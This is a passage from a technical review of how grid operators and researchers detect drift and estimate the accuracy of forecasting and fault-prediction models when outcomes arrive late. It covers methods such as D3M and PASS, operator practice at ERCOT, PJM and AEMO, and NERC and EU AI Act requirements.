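Retraining moves the reference in a similar way. Each update removes some of the error drift has caused, so the live model's residuals may never accumulate enough evidence for an alarm. Han and colleagues showed this with a correction layer that kept learning on top of pretrained forecasting models. After they introduced a lasting change, the layer absorbed it within 96 steps, and a detector on the corrected forecasts' residuals raised no alarms in 45 runs. On the residuals of the original, frozen models, the same detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of the 45 runs, and it raised none in matching runs without the change.

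The layer absorbed the change quickly, but its corrected forecasts were less accurate than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons when it learned only from outcomes that would have been available in practice. A frozen copy is therefore useful both for detecting drift and for checking whether retraining helps.

Engineers can save a copy of the model as it was when they approved it, give it the same inputs as the live model, and run CUSUM or a test martingale on the copy's residuals. An alarm means that the grid has changed, but the live model may have adapted successfully, so the operator also has to compare the live model's error with a fixed limit. Comparing each new version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. If the average error starts at 2% and each yearly retraining leaves it 5% higher in relative terms, no single step looks serious, but after ten years the error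 is about 3.3%.

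## Estimating accuracy before the true outcomes are known

A frozen copy of a model reveals drift only once its errors are known. Some outcomes arrive late, and others never arrive. If a crew replaces a transformer early, for example, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, meaning inputs without outcomes. All of these estimates depend on an assumption about how the data have changed.

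### Why inputs alone cannot settle the question

Suppose a simple model classifies a transformer as faulty whenever its smart-meter readings are abnormal. Last year crews inspected 1,000 transformers and found 60 faults among the 240 with abnormal readings and 40 among the 760 with normal ones. This year 320 transformers have abnormal readings, and nobody has inspected any of them.

One explanation for the rise in abnormal readings is covariate shift, in which each kind of reading carries the same risk as before. Another is label shift, in which P(Y) changes while P(X given Y) stays the same. In that case, faults have become more common, but faulty units still give abnormal readings 60% of the time and sound units 20% of the time. Since 32% of readings are now abnormal, the new fault rate q must satisfy 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.32, so q is 30%.

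| Assumption | Faults among the 320 units called faulty | Faults among the 680 units called sound | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80 | 36 | 72% |
| Label shift | 180 | 120 | 74% |

The inputs are the same in both rows, so a method that uses only inputs must produce the same estimate of missed faults for both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 42 in one of them. Without any assumption, the number of missed faults could be anything from 0 to 680. The model's accuracy is almost the same in both rows, so even a good estimate of accuracy would help little in estimating missed faults.

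Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the old data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs only if, together with the assumptions about the shift, they determine P(Y given X). Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor. More inputs don't help because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, they make the estimate of P(X) more precise but can't reveal which relation between X and Y produced the outcomes.

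The calculation can be easy if the engineer assumes a particular kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the engineer weights each old error by the ratio of its input's new frequency to its old frequency, as in weighted conformal prediction. The 40 missed faults get a weight of 680/760, which gives about 36. This method also requires the new inputs to lie within the range of the old ones. For label shift, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) provides confidence intervals, which become more conservative as the number of classes grows. A weaker assumption gives only an upper limit on the number of errors. For example, if no combination of reading and condition has become more than twice as common, there are at most 80 missed faults.

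### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier usually attaches a probability to each answer. If it is 90% confident in half its answers and 70% confident in the rest, its average confidence is 80%. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that a well-calibrated model's average confidence should match its accuracy. Its average confidence on new inputs can therefore be used to estimate its accuracy on them. This assumes the model stays calibrated after the shift, but Garg and colleagues point out that neural networks calibrated on old data rarely do.

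Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy using a confidence threshold matched to its known accuracy, instead of its average confidence. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong. Engineers find the confidence level that exactly 100 of those cases fall below, say 72%. If 180 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases fall below 72%, the estimated error rate is 18%. The 100 least confident cases needn't be the ones the model got wrong, because only the counts have to match. The method can therefore still give a good estimate for a model that overstates its confidence everywhere.

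This method assumes that the threshold still matches the error rate on the new data. The assumption held up well on image and text benchmarks with corrupted pictures, re-collected datasets and new subpopulations, where Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods did. They acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts in the data.

Concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, can make these estimates wrong. A demand forecast predicts a number rather than a class, but an engineer can still use its stated uncertainty to estimate how often it will miss by more than, say, 800 MW. In the invented April example, with a standard deviation of 400 MW, that estimate is about 5%. After new solar panels cut demand by 1,200 MW, the forecast misses by more than 800 MW 84% of the time, but the estimate is still 5% because the weather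 and the calendar look the same as before.

Accuracy is the wrong quantity to estimate when failures are rare. If 1% of transformers fail each year, a model that calls them all safe is 99% accurate. The sum of the predicted failure probabilities for the units left in service is more useful, because it gives the expected number of missed failures if the probabilities are calibrated.

### Disagreement between models

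When two classifiers give different answers for the same transformer, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of units, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. This bound holds under any shift in the data, but it doesn't identify the worse model, and two models that agree may both be wrong.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to raise an alarm. Their method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), starts from the fact that many different models fit the same training data about equally well. Suppose the true relation between input and outcome is one of them and hasn't changed. If the deployed model then makes more errors on new data, it must disagree more with at least one well-fitting model, namely the true relation. D3M looks for such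 a rise in three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of possible outputs instead of a single one. Each random draw from that range acts as a slightly different model that should fit the training data about as well. The deployed model uses the average over the draws.
2. Set a reference level. Take a random batch of held-out inputs, say 50, and compare the deployed model's answers with those of 5,000 draws. Record the share of inputs on which the most divergent draw disagrees, and repeat this for 1,000 batches.
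3. Collect 50 new inputs and do the same calculation. Raise an alarm if the result reaches the level that only 10% of the reference values exceed.

If that level is 30%, for instance, an alarm requires a draw that disagrees on at least 15 of the 50 new inputs. When nothing has changed, about one batch in ten causes a false alarm.

The guarantees apply to an idealised version with two classes that searches through all well-fitting models instead of sampling them. If no well-fitting model disagrees more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most

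α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d)),

where α is the chosen rate, n is the number of training examples, ε₀ is a safety margin on the training error and d measures the complexity of the models. The second term becomes negligible with enough training data. The number of new inputs needed for detection grows roughly as 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement and ε is the deployed model's original error rate. With ξ at 30%, a model with a 10% error rate needs about four times as many inputs as one with a 5% error rate.

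These guarantees are about disagreement, and the proof that links it to lower accuracy has a gap. The proof assumes that disagreement rises by at least twice the distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can't change by more than the distance, and no real shift can meet the condition. The evidence that D3M detects falling accuracy is therefore experimental.

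Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where accuracy is known to fall: heart-disease records from new hospitals, a re-collected set of everyday photographs, and tissue images from another hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| Number of new inputs | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
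| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 inputs, an older disagreement method called Detectron did better than D3M on heart disease (82%) and photographs (83%), but it needs the original training data and further training during monitoring. D3M's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients. The table counts only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, a filter an operator could apply before deployment. But the researchers also chose settings partly for their high detection rates, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

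A monitor should also not raise an alarm when a shift doesn't hurt the model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within 14 days of hospital admission. Its performance barely changed from 2018 to 2021, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change, as did all the methods they compared it with.

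D3M can miss a concept shift, because models trained on the same outdated outcomes can all be wrong in the same way. It also has little power if the well-fitting models disagree at least as much on familiar inputs as on new ones. This second problem is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

### Testing whether instability risk stays under a limit

For grid stability, the operator may care less about a model's accuracy than about whether too many operating points have become unstable. *Learning to Test* describes a test of whether the share of unstable operating points exceeds a set limit. The test uses only the operating context, such as loads, renewable output and the network's configuration.

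The researchers start with contexts from a safe period and simulations of how the grid responds in each. They train a neural network to compress each context into a few numbers, called a code. The training favours codes that help to reconstruct the simulated response, with an extra penalty for understating instability, and codes that spread evenly over their range. If R₀ is the distribution of codes for stable cases and R₁ the distribution for unstable ones, the codes of a new batch follow

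Q = (1 − p)R₀ + pR₁.

If R₀ and R₁ haven't changed, Q reveals p. This is the label-shift assumption applied to codes instead of raw inputs.

The test compares the new codes with a reference mixture in which α/2 of the cases are unstable. The distance between them is |p − α/2| times the distance between R₀ and R₁. If the limit α is 5%, the reference contains 2.5% unstable cases, so every safe batch is within 2.5 percentage points of it. A batch with 20% unstable cases is 17.5 points away. The researchers set the alarm threshold by resampling so that chance variation triggers an alarm in at most about 10% of safe batches.

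They compared five approaches on simulated faults in the standard 39-bus network, with a limit of 5%.

| Method | False alarms with no unstable cases | Missed alarms with 20% unstable cases |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Test* | 10% | 1% |
| Codes trained only to reconstruct the response | 11% | 0% |
| Codes trained only to spread evenly | 12% | 71% |
| Direct comparison of contexts | 1% | 18% |
| Classifier trained to predict instability | 100% | 0% |

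Reconstruction alone worked just as well as the full method on this benchmark. The extra training goals did help on two simulated mechanical systems, a damped spring and a pendulum, where the full method had false-alarm rates of 13 to 14% and missed at most 2% of unsafe shifts. Reconstruction alone always raised a false alarm on the spring and never detected the unsafe shift on the pendulum.

On the power network, the researchers changed only the share of unstable cases, so the assumption about R₀ and R₁ held by construction. A real change in the generation mix could alter both R₀ and R₁. With enough data, the test still detects an unsafe batch if the change in these distributions, as a fraction of the distance between them, is smaller than p − α. With a 5% limit, this margin is 0.15 when 20% of cases are unstable, but only 0.01 when 6% are.

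The impossibility result applies here too. Suppose 10% of new operating points have more inverter-based generation than any point the engineers simulated. The data are equally consistent with the grid being stable at all of those points and with it being unstable at all of them, and these two possibilities fall on opposite sides of the 5% limit. The engineers can distinguish between them only by simulating some of the new points.

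### Choosing which outcomes to obtain

Checking a few outcomes can show which kind of shift has occurred when the inputs alone can't. In the example of faulty transformers, suppose crews inspect 50 randomly chosen units from the 680 that the model classified as sound. The chance of finding six or more faults is about 5% under covariate shift and 90% under label shift. Unlabelled data can add to this evidence. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) simulated a concept shift with unchanged inputs and found that a sequential test detected the shift significantly more often using both labelled and unlabelled cases than using labelled cases alone.

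Labeling cases at random works poorly when drift affects only a small part of the input space. If 1% of cases are affected, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) presents PASS, which uses earlier errors to choose which cases to label.

PASS divides each round's budget in two. One part goes to cases similar to those with large past errors. It picks an earlier case with a probability proportional to its squared residual, so an error three times as large is nine times as likely to attract a new label, and then requests an outcome close to that case. The other part goes to regions with no recent labels, and the longer a region has gone without one, the more likely PASS is to choose it. The monitor then tracks either the average of the largest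 errors or the spread of all errors. If θₜ is that measure and θ₀ its normal value, the running total is

zₜ = λ max(0, θₜ − θ₀) + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁,

and an alarm follows when z passes a preset limit. With λ = 0.2, as in the simulations, each new round gets a weight of 20%.

Pyeon and colleagues simulated drift in 1% of the input space, with 20 labels per round and an average of 200 rounds before a false alarm. PASS detected sudden changes in 38.62% fewer rounds on average than random sampling. Small changes were still hard to detect. On a test function with two inputs and an even split of the budget, a shift of three noise standard deviations took about 21 rounds to detect. A shift of one standard deviation took 147 rounds, not much less than the average of 200 before a false alarm.

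They also tried PASS on British electricity prices because detailed market data can be expensive to buy. The model predicted half-hourly day-ahead prices from the hour of the day and solar's share of generation. They set the alarm limit with data from 2020, a fairly stable year, and monitored the model on data from 2022, when the energy crisis weakened the usual link between more solar power and lower prices.

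| Half-hours observed per day | How they were chosen | First alarm in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 48 | At random | August |
| 8 of 48 | PASS | Around March 9 |
| 48 of 48 | All | Similar to PASS |

PASS also showed where the model was failing, because its labels clustered between about 4 and 5 p.m., when prices had risen most. But the test covered a single market in an extreme year, and traders could see the crisis without a monitor, so the result is better evidence that PASS reduces the number of labels needed than that it can find a silent failure.

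Like targeted spot checks of a surrogate, labels chosen this way give a biased estimate of overall accuracy. If engineers know the probability πᵢ that case i was selected, they can correct for this by estimating the average error over all N cases as

(1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled cases,

where eᵢ is the error on case i. If crews inspect one in twenty of the units that a model calls sound, for example, each inspected unit counts twenty times. It is simpler to reserve part of the budget for random selection.

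### When maintenance hides the outcome

Maintenance guided by the model's predictions also affects which outcomes become visible. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 transformers as likely to fail this year. If nobody acted, 50 of those and 20 of the other 900 would fail. Crews replace all 100, so the records show only the 20 failures among the unflagged units. The model's measured performance then depends on how an analyst counts the replacements.

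| How the analyst counts the 100 replaced units | Share of flags that seem correct | Share of failures that the model seems to catch |
|---|---|---|
| As units that did not fail | 0% | 0% |
| As failures prevented | 100% | 83% |
| Correctly, if the true outcomes were known | 50% | 71% |

The first method makes a useful model look worthless. It could also trigger a sequential alarm for a concept shift that the maintenance created. A model retrained on these records would learn that readings that used to precede failures are harmless. A milder version of the problem affects demand forecasts when an operator asks customers to use less electricity. If PJM had left these reductions out of its peak figure for Winter Storm Elliott, the forecast error would have looked smaller.

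The most direct remedy is to leave a random sample of flagged units in service. If crews leave 20 of the 100, about ten will fail, causing about ten outages. Each failure represents five flagged units, so the estimate is 50 failures, with a standard error of about 10. A utility could limit the sample to transformers that serve few customers, but the estimate would then apply only to similar transformers. If crews can't replace every flagged unit at once, they can do the work in random order and use the units still waiting as a comparison group, which causes no extra outages.

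Without a random sample, an analyst can try to weight each unit left in service by one over its probability of being left. This fails if crews replace every flagged unit, because the probability for those units is zero and the data contain no comparable outcomes. It also fails if the crews' choices depend on something nobody recorded, such as rust. If they replace the rustiest units first, the ones they leave are in better condition than their records suggest, so the estimated number of failures will be too low.

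Crews can also examine the transformers they remove. This causes no outages and can confirm that a flagged unit was badly worn. But a worn transformer might have lasted several more years, so the utility would still need failure records from similar units that stayed in service.

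## How grid operators monitor their models and what the rules require

Grid operators publish far less about monitoring than researchers do, and the checks they describe are simpler than test martingales or disagreement among neural networks. Operators compare forecasts with outcomes, report average errors and retrain their models often. Warnings about unfamiliar inputs appear mostly in advisory papers, and the binding rules on grid reliability seldom mention AI.

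### ERCOT's daily retraining

The Texas operator ERCOT manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasters that run around the clock. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big users that can cut their consumption at short notice. Both work in the same way:

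1. The software fetches historical and real-time data and checks them for missing values and outliers.
2. At the start of each day, it trains seven models on the last 240 hours, or ten days.
3. Each model forecasts the next 24 hours, and the software averages the seven results.
4. The software updates the forecast every hour.

A neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions. The table gives the average errors for what ERCOT calls a typical week.

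| Forecast | All hours | 6 to 9 a.m. | 4 to 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in batteries | 6.23% (619 MWh) | 6.35% (631 MWh) | 4.32% (429 MWh) |
| Large flexible loads | 6.62% (185 MW) | 4.83% (135 MW) | 16.01% (449 MW) |

The three evening hours make up an eighth of the day but account for 30% of the large-load error. In the other 21 hours the average error is about 148 MW, a third of the evening average. An engineer who saw only the weekly average of 6.62% would have no reason to look at the evening, when spare generation is often scarcest.

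The evening figure may be too low. Dividing each large-load error in megawatts by its percentage gives about 2,800 MW in all three columns, so ERCOT seems to have calculated the percentages from a fixed load rather than the load in each hour. If large users cut back in the evening because power is expensive, the error is more than 16% of what they consumed.

ERCOT describes no drift alarm for either tool, and the paper gives no error limit at which staff would stop using a forecast. The outlier check can catch a faulty meter reading, but it doesn't test whether the model still works, and it might flag the first readings from a large new user as faulty. By contrast, ERCOT's 2013 standards for its state estimator set error limits.

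Daily retraining partly replaces an alarm, because the model adapts whether or not anyone notices a change. Suppose a new user starts drawing a constant 300 MW, and the forecast is the average of the last ten days at the same hour. The error is 300 MW on the first day, falls by 30 MW a day and reaches zero on the eleventh. If the change is lasting, the model probably adapts faster than an engineer could investigate an alarm and approve a new model.

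Averaging seven models helps less than one might expect, because they all learn from the same ten days. Six are of types usually built from decision trees, which predict by averaging past outcomes and so rarely forecast a load above the highest in their training data. If the new user pushes demand 300 MW above that level and only the seventh model predicts the increase, the average forecast rises by just 43 MW.

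A short training window also drops older examples. Ten days of mild weather and low prices contain no example of large users shutting down during a price spike, so the model would be poorly fitted to the next spike, even if its earlier training data had included many. This could explain part of the evening error, though ERCOT doesn't give a cause. Any sequential alarm would also work best on a frozen copy of the model.

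ERCOT has also had trouble with silent errors in real-time pricing. Its market staff check prices for anomalies, most of which come from wrong input data in the software that dispatches power stations. They have relied on fixed rules, and some problems could remain undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a replacement that combines statistical outlier tests with machine learning. The paper also lists, but only as a potential use, a tool that would warn operators of weather patterns likely to cause large errors in net-load forecasts. This would come close to warning them that a forecasting model is about to leave its domain of competence.

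### Why PJM dropped working models

PJM's experience suggests that detecting a decline in a model's performance is often easier than getting someone to act on it. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, describe "model degradation", a loss of performance as current data diverge from the data and assumptions used to build a model. Their example is the pandemic, when weekday peak demand in PJM's territory fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020. They say gradual degradation makes it hard to tell when to retrain a model or switch to a backup. Alarms and dashboards help only if staff are available to respond.

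In 2019 PJM set up a machine-learning team of volunteers who kept their regular jobs. One of its projects forecast net interchange, the power that flows between PJM and neighbouring grids. The model performed exceptionally well at some of the connections, and the team planned to put it into service. PJM ended the project because nobody had the time to evaluate and maintain the model.

After a member's default caused large losses, PJM started a second project to find unusual bids in the market for financial transmission rights, contracts that protect buyers against the cost of congestion on the grid. The software displayed outliers on dashboards, but volunteers weren't always available to watch them. An outlier wasn't necessarily a problem, and PJM had no procedure for what to do after finding one. Then the market data changed so much that some displays became inaccurate or stopped working.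 A monitor also learns what is normal from past data, so drift can disable it along with the model it checks.

The third case involved detecting anomalies in demand at individual points on the network. Anomalies appeared on the map as a storm crossed an area, so the detector worked. But operators could do nothing with the information, and PJM discontinued the project.

By contrast, a dedicated team is responsible for PJM's main demand forecast and dispatchers rely on it, although the statistics used to check it are simple. Walter and colleagues report that more than 333 employees have spent nearly 4,000 hours on an internal course in data skills, or about 12 hours each. This training may help staff notice when data stop following old patterns, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for a model.

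### What operators track

Australia's market operator, AEMO, publishes some of the most regular figures on forecast accuracy. It releases quarterly figures on price-responsive resources, and the national electricity rules require it to report at least once a year on the accuracy of its long-range forecasts and on improvements to its methods. The yearly report can help improve the following year's methods, but it is too infrequent to warn of problems with the next day's forecast.

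| Model | What the operator tracks | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM demand forecast | Error at the peak hour, against a 3% benchmark | Daily, with a monthly review | Forecasting team |
| ISO New England demand forecast, under the procedure in force until at least late 2025 | Lasting gaps of more than 400 MW, and each model's record over the past week | During the day | Forecasters |
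| ERCOT battery and large-load forecasts | Average error, with separate morning and evening figures | One week published | Not stated |
| AEMO long-range forecasts | Accuracy of demand and supply forecasts | Yearly | AEMO |
| AEMO forecasts of price-responsive resources | Uptake and forecast accuracy | Quarterly, with yearly comments | AEMO |

Every accuracy measure in the table is calculated from actual outcomes, and none compares a model's inputs with its training data. Relying on outcomes works reasonably well for a day-ahead forecast but not for ranking transformers by failure risk.

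AEMO also uses machine learning to estimate how uncertain its forecasts are. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of system operators, describes a model called the Forecast Uncertainty Measure. It takes account of the weather, the time of day, the day of the year and past data, and AEMO uses it to set reserves. The traditional rule, N-2, asks for enough reserve to survive the loss of two major units. The model overrides this rule only when it estimates a greater need, so the requirement is

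reserve = max(N-2 requirement, model's estimate).

AEMO uses the larger of the N-2 requirement and the model's estimate. If N-2 requires 1,400 MW, AEMO uses 1,800 MW when the model estimates 1,800 and 1,400 MW when it estimates 1,000. A model that has become too confident therefore can't lower the reserve below the level set by the old rule, although one that has become too cautious wastes money. This limits the damage from drift but doesn't detect it. If the real need rose to 2,000 MW and the model still estimated 1,000, the reserve would be 600 MW short and the shortfall wouldn't show up in the calculation.

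Operators from Australia, California, Ireland, Denmark, Texas and Great Britain took part in the session that the brief summarises. Most were exploring machine learning to forecast generation or set reserves. The brief recommends building trust in AI tools, cooperating with other operators and researchers, keeping up with new technology and considering uses such as staff training. None of these four recommendations deals with checking a model after deployment.

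### What advisory papers recommend

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the US grid, but it has addressed machine learning in control rooms mainly through advice. Its 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, recommends that a system warn its users when inputs don't match its training data and hand over to a human when conditions fall outside the range it can handle. The paper notes that a model's stated confidence is often calculated on the assumption that the data haven't changed.

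These recommendations go further than anything ERCOT or PJM describes doing. They don't specify a method, so a simple range check on each variable would satisfy them if read literally. Because input checks can miss a concept shift, an operator who followed the advice would still need to track the model's errors.

Texas RE, the organisation that oversees compliance with reliability standards in the ERCOT region, rates AI as a moderate risk. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for its members, recommends validated data with clear owners, models whose results staff can explain, and human review of model recommendations. It also advises companies to fit AI into the existing reliability and cybersecurity standards. In its outline of real-time use, the model makes a prediction from new data, an operator reviews it, and a decision follows. The outline has no step that uses the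 actual outcome to test the model.

One of Dziho's own teaching examples shows the limits of human review. A classifier labels connection points on a small distribution network as normal or at risk of voltage problems. In the test, it flagged 18 points, 16 of them correctly, and missed five others that were at risk. A reviewer who examined every flagged point could remove the two false alarms but would not see the five missed points. To find those, the reviewer would also need to spot-check unflagged points.

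Stewart and colleagues, in the Idaho National Laboratory report, propose matching safeguards to the consequences of a mistake. High-consequence actions, such as automatic network protection, may need a fallback and manual operation, while low-consequence ones, such as customer energy reports, can be more automated. They also describe designs in which a neural network proposes an action and a physical calculation or a simpler optimisation verifies it.

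In one of their examples, the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, is working with Hitachi and Nvidia on software to speed up studies of how new power stations would affect the grid. The studies take 18 to 27 months, and the operator hopes to cut that by up to 80%, to roughly four or five months. Applicants can still choose a conventional study. The report describes this option only as a baseline, but engineers could run some projects through both processes to learn how often the results differ.

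Smaller utilities often buy software with a model already inside and have little power to make vendors change it, according to Stewart and colleagues. A vendor may also go out of business while its product is still in use. Even without access to the model, a utility can record the forecasts it receives and compare them with outcomes and a simple baseline. Checking inputs against the training data is harder because the vendor may not disclose what those data were.

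The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for organisations to monitor AI systems in production and to assign responsibility for switching off a system whose performance no longer fits its intended use. That kind of responsibility was missing in PJM's trials. The framework is voluntary and gives no error limits for particular industries. In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance in May 2025 on the ethical use of AI, covering governance, risk and staff skills. It sets out good practice but adds no legal duties, and companies remain bound by their licence conditions and other existing obligations.

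### Mandatory standards in the United States

Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electric sector and expected adoption to outpace standards. Some models are still regulated, because reliability standards usually apply to a task, such as assessing the state of the grid, whichever software performs it.

TOP-010-1(i) is probably the most relevant standard. Transmission operators must assess at least every half hour whether the grid is secure now and would remain so after a failure. The standard requires them to have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis behind these assessments, a way to show that quality to control-room staff, and a plan for dealing with problems. It also requires a warning when the software that processes real-time alarms fails. NERC wrote it with conventional tools such as state estimators in mind, but if an operator used a surrogate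 model in its real-time assessments, the same duties would seem to apply, and a check of power-balance mismatch could be one of the criteria.

Another standard, MOD-033, requires planners to compare their power-flow model with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. They must also have guidelines for deciding when the difference is unacceptable and for resolving it. This is much like checking a learned model for drift, although two years is a long time on a grid where rooftop solar grows by 25% a year. NERC submitted a new version, MOD-033-3, for approval in November 2025, according to a February 2026 notice from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). It was among the standards that followed a 2023 order on solar plants, batteries and other equipment that connects through inverters.

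Demand forecasts have looser requirements. Under TOP-002-5, the companies that balance supply and demand need a method for producing a five-day hourly forecast during extreme cold. The standard specifies what the forecast has to consider but doesn't limit its error. PJM set its 3% benchmark itself. The rules apply even less to a ranking of street-level transformers for replacement, because NERC's standards mostly cover the high-voltage grid and state regulators oversee local distribution.

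In July 2026, FERC (2026) ordered mandatory standards for computational loads, meaning data centres as users of electricity. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. Despite the word "computational", these rules address the effect of data centres on the grid's stability and do not cover how grid operators monitor their forecasting models.

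### The EU AI Act

The European Union has written monitoring duties for AI into law, but they don't yet apply to electricity. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027. If a system is already in service by then, the duties generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have separate arrangements.

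The Act divides responsibilities between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A grid operator that builds a forecaster for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Before use** | State the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can oversee it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and authority |
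| **During use** | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Monitor the system according to the instructions and keep its logs for at least six months |
| **When something goes wrong** | Correct the system and report serious incidents | Tell the provider and the authorities about a risk, and suspend use |

Deployers must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control those data. The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. The Act requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, but it doesn't prescribe a drift test, an alarm threshold or a schedule of checks. An operator could therefore comply with simple error tracking in one case and might need much more in another.

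Some of the Act's duties apply to known problems with grid models. Providers of systems that keep learning have to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This happens to a model that predicts transformer failures if crews replace the units it flags and engineers then retrain it on the remaining failures. The Act also allows for planned retraining. Changes that the provider specified at the system's first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. A forecasting model retrained daily, like ERCOT's, could qualify if its documentation described the process and the expected changes in performance.

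All of this depends on whether a grid model is a safety component. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines one as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A demand forecast doesn't seem to perform a safety function, because its main purpose is to schedule generation. It could still qualify under the second part of the definition, since a large enough error can leave too few power stations running and force the operator to cut off customers.

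The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading for infrastructure. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A grid can't function for long without some forecast of demand, and reserves and dispatchers can keep a bad forecast from causing a blackout. On this reading, an ordinary day-ahead forecasting model would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

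A surrogate that screens the grid for dangerous states is more likely to count as a safety component, especially if its answer triggers a protective action without human review. Transformer rankings fall between the two, because a missed fault can start a fire but the rankings usually guide maintenance and don't operate any protection. Operators may also be able to use an exemption for systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption is easier to justify for a forecast that dispatchers review and adjust, as PJM's do, than for one that feeds directly into automatic control.

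## What to do after an alarm

When a model rarely fails, most alarms are false. Suppose a demand model is outside its domain of competence for 20 hours a year, and an alarm that checks it every hour catches 80% of those hours with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The alarm goes off in 16 of the 20 hours and in about 87 of the other 8,740. The operator gets about 103 alarms a year, or about two a week. Fewer than one in six is correct, and the alarm misses four of the hours when the model is outside its domain.

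### Setting the threshold by cost

Let C be the cost of responding to an alarm and L the loss from a bad hour without a response. If a response prevents the whole loss, it pays when

P(bad hour given an alarm) × L > C.

With 16 correct alarms out of 103, L has to be more than 6.5 times C. But to choose a threshold, the operator has to consider what each additional alarm adds. The table compares the alarm above with two invented alternatives. The last three columns give the yearly cost of responses and missed hours, in multiples of C.

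| Threshold | Bad hours caught | False alarms | Cost if L = 10C | Cost if L = 50C | Cost if L = 500C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 of 20 | 9 | 119 | 519 | 5,019 |
| Medium | 16 of 20 | 87 | 143 | 303 | 2,103 |
| Low | 19 of 20 | 437 | 466 | 506 | 956 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 84 alarms and catches six more bad hours, so it is worthwhile only if L is more than 14 times C. The low threshold is worthwhile only if L is more than about 118 times C. An operator can also combine two thresholds, using a low one to trigger a cheap response, such as adding a little reserve, and a high one to take the model out of service.

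The calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may stop reacting if they see more than five false alarms for every correct one.

### Finding the cause

If recorded demand at a group of substations falls by 300 MW, the cause could be new rooftop panels (a concept shift), unusually mild weather (a covariate shift) or a failed data feed that the software filled with zeros. Retraining would help if the cause were new panels, but it would do harm if the feed had failed, because the model would learn a drop in demand that never happened.

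Engineers can first test for a fault by comparing the readings with neighbouring meters and checking whether the change began with a software update. If the data are sound and the inputs are unusual, covariate shift is likely. Biased residuals on familiar inputs suggest concept shift. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) describes a system that automates part of this diagnosis. It treats an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a sign of changed inputs and the forecast error as a sign of a changed relation, and each triggers an update to a different part of the model. A broken sensor could raise either error, so someone still has to check the data.

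Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, estimate how much each data fault hurts a model before the outcomes arrive:

1. Take older cases with known outcomes.
2. Reproduce the current faults in them. If a variable is now missing in 60% of cases, delete it from 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the live software does.
3. Weight the old cases so that the variables unaffected by the faults are distributed as they are now.
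4. Run the model on these cases and score it, which gives an estimate of its current accuracy.
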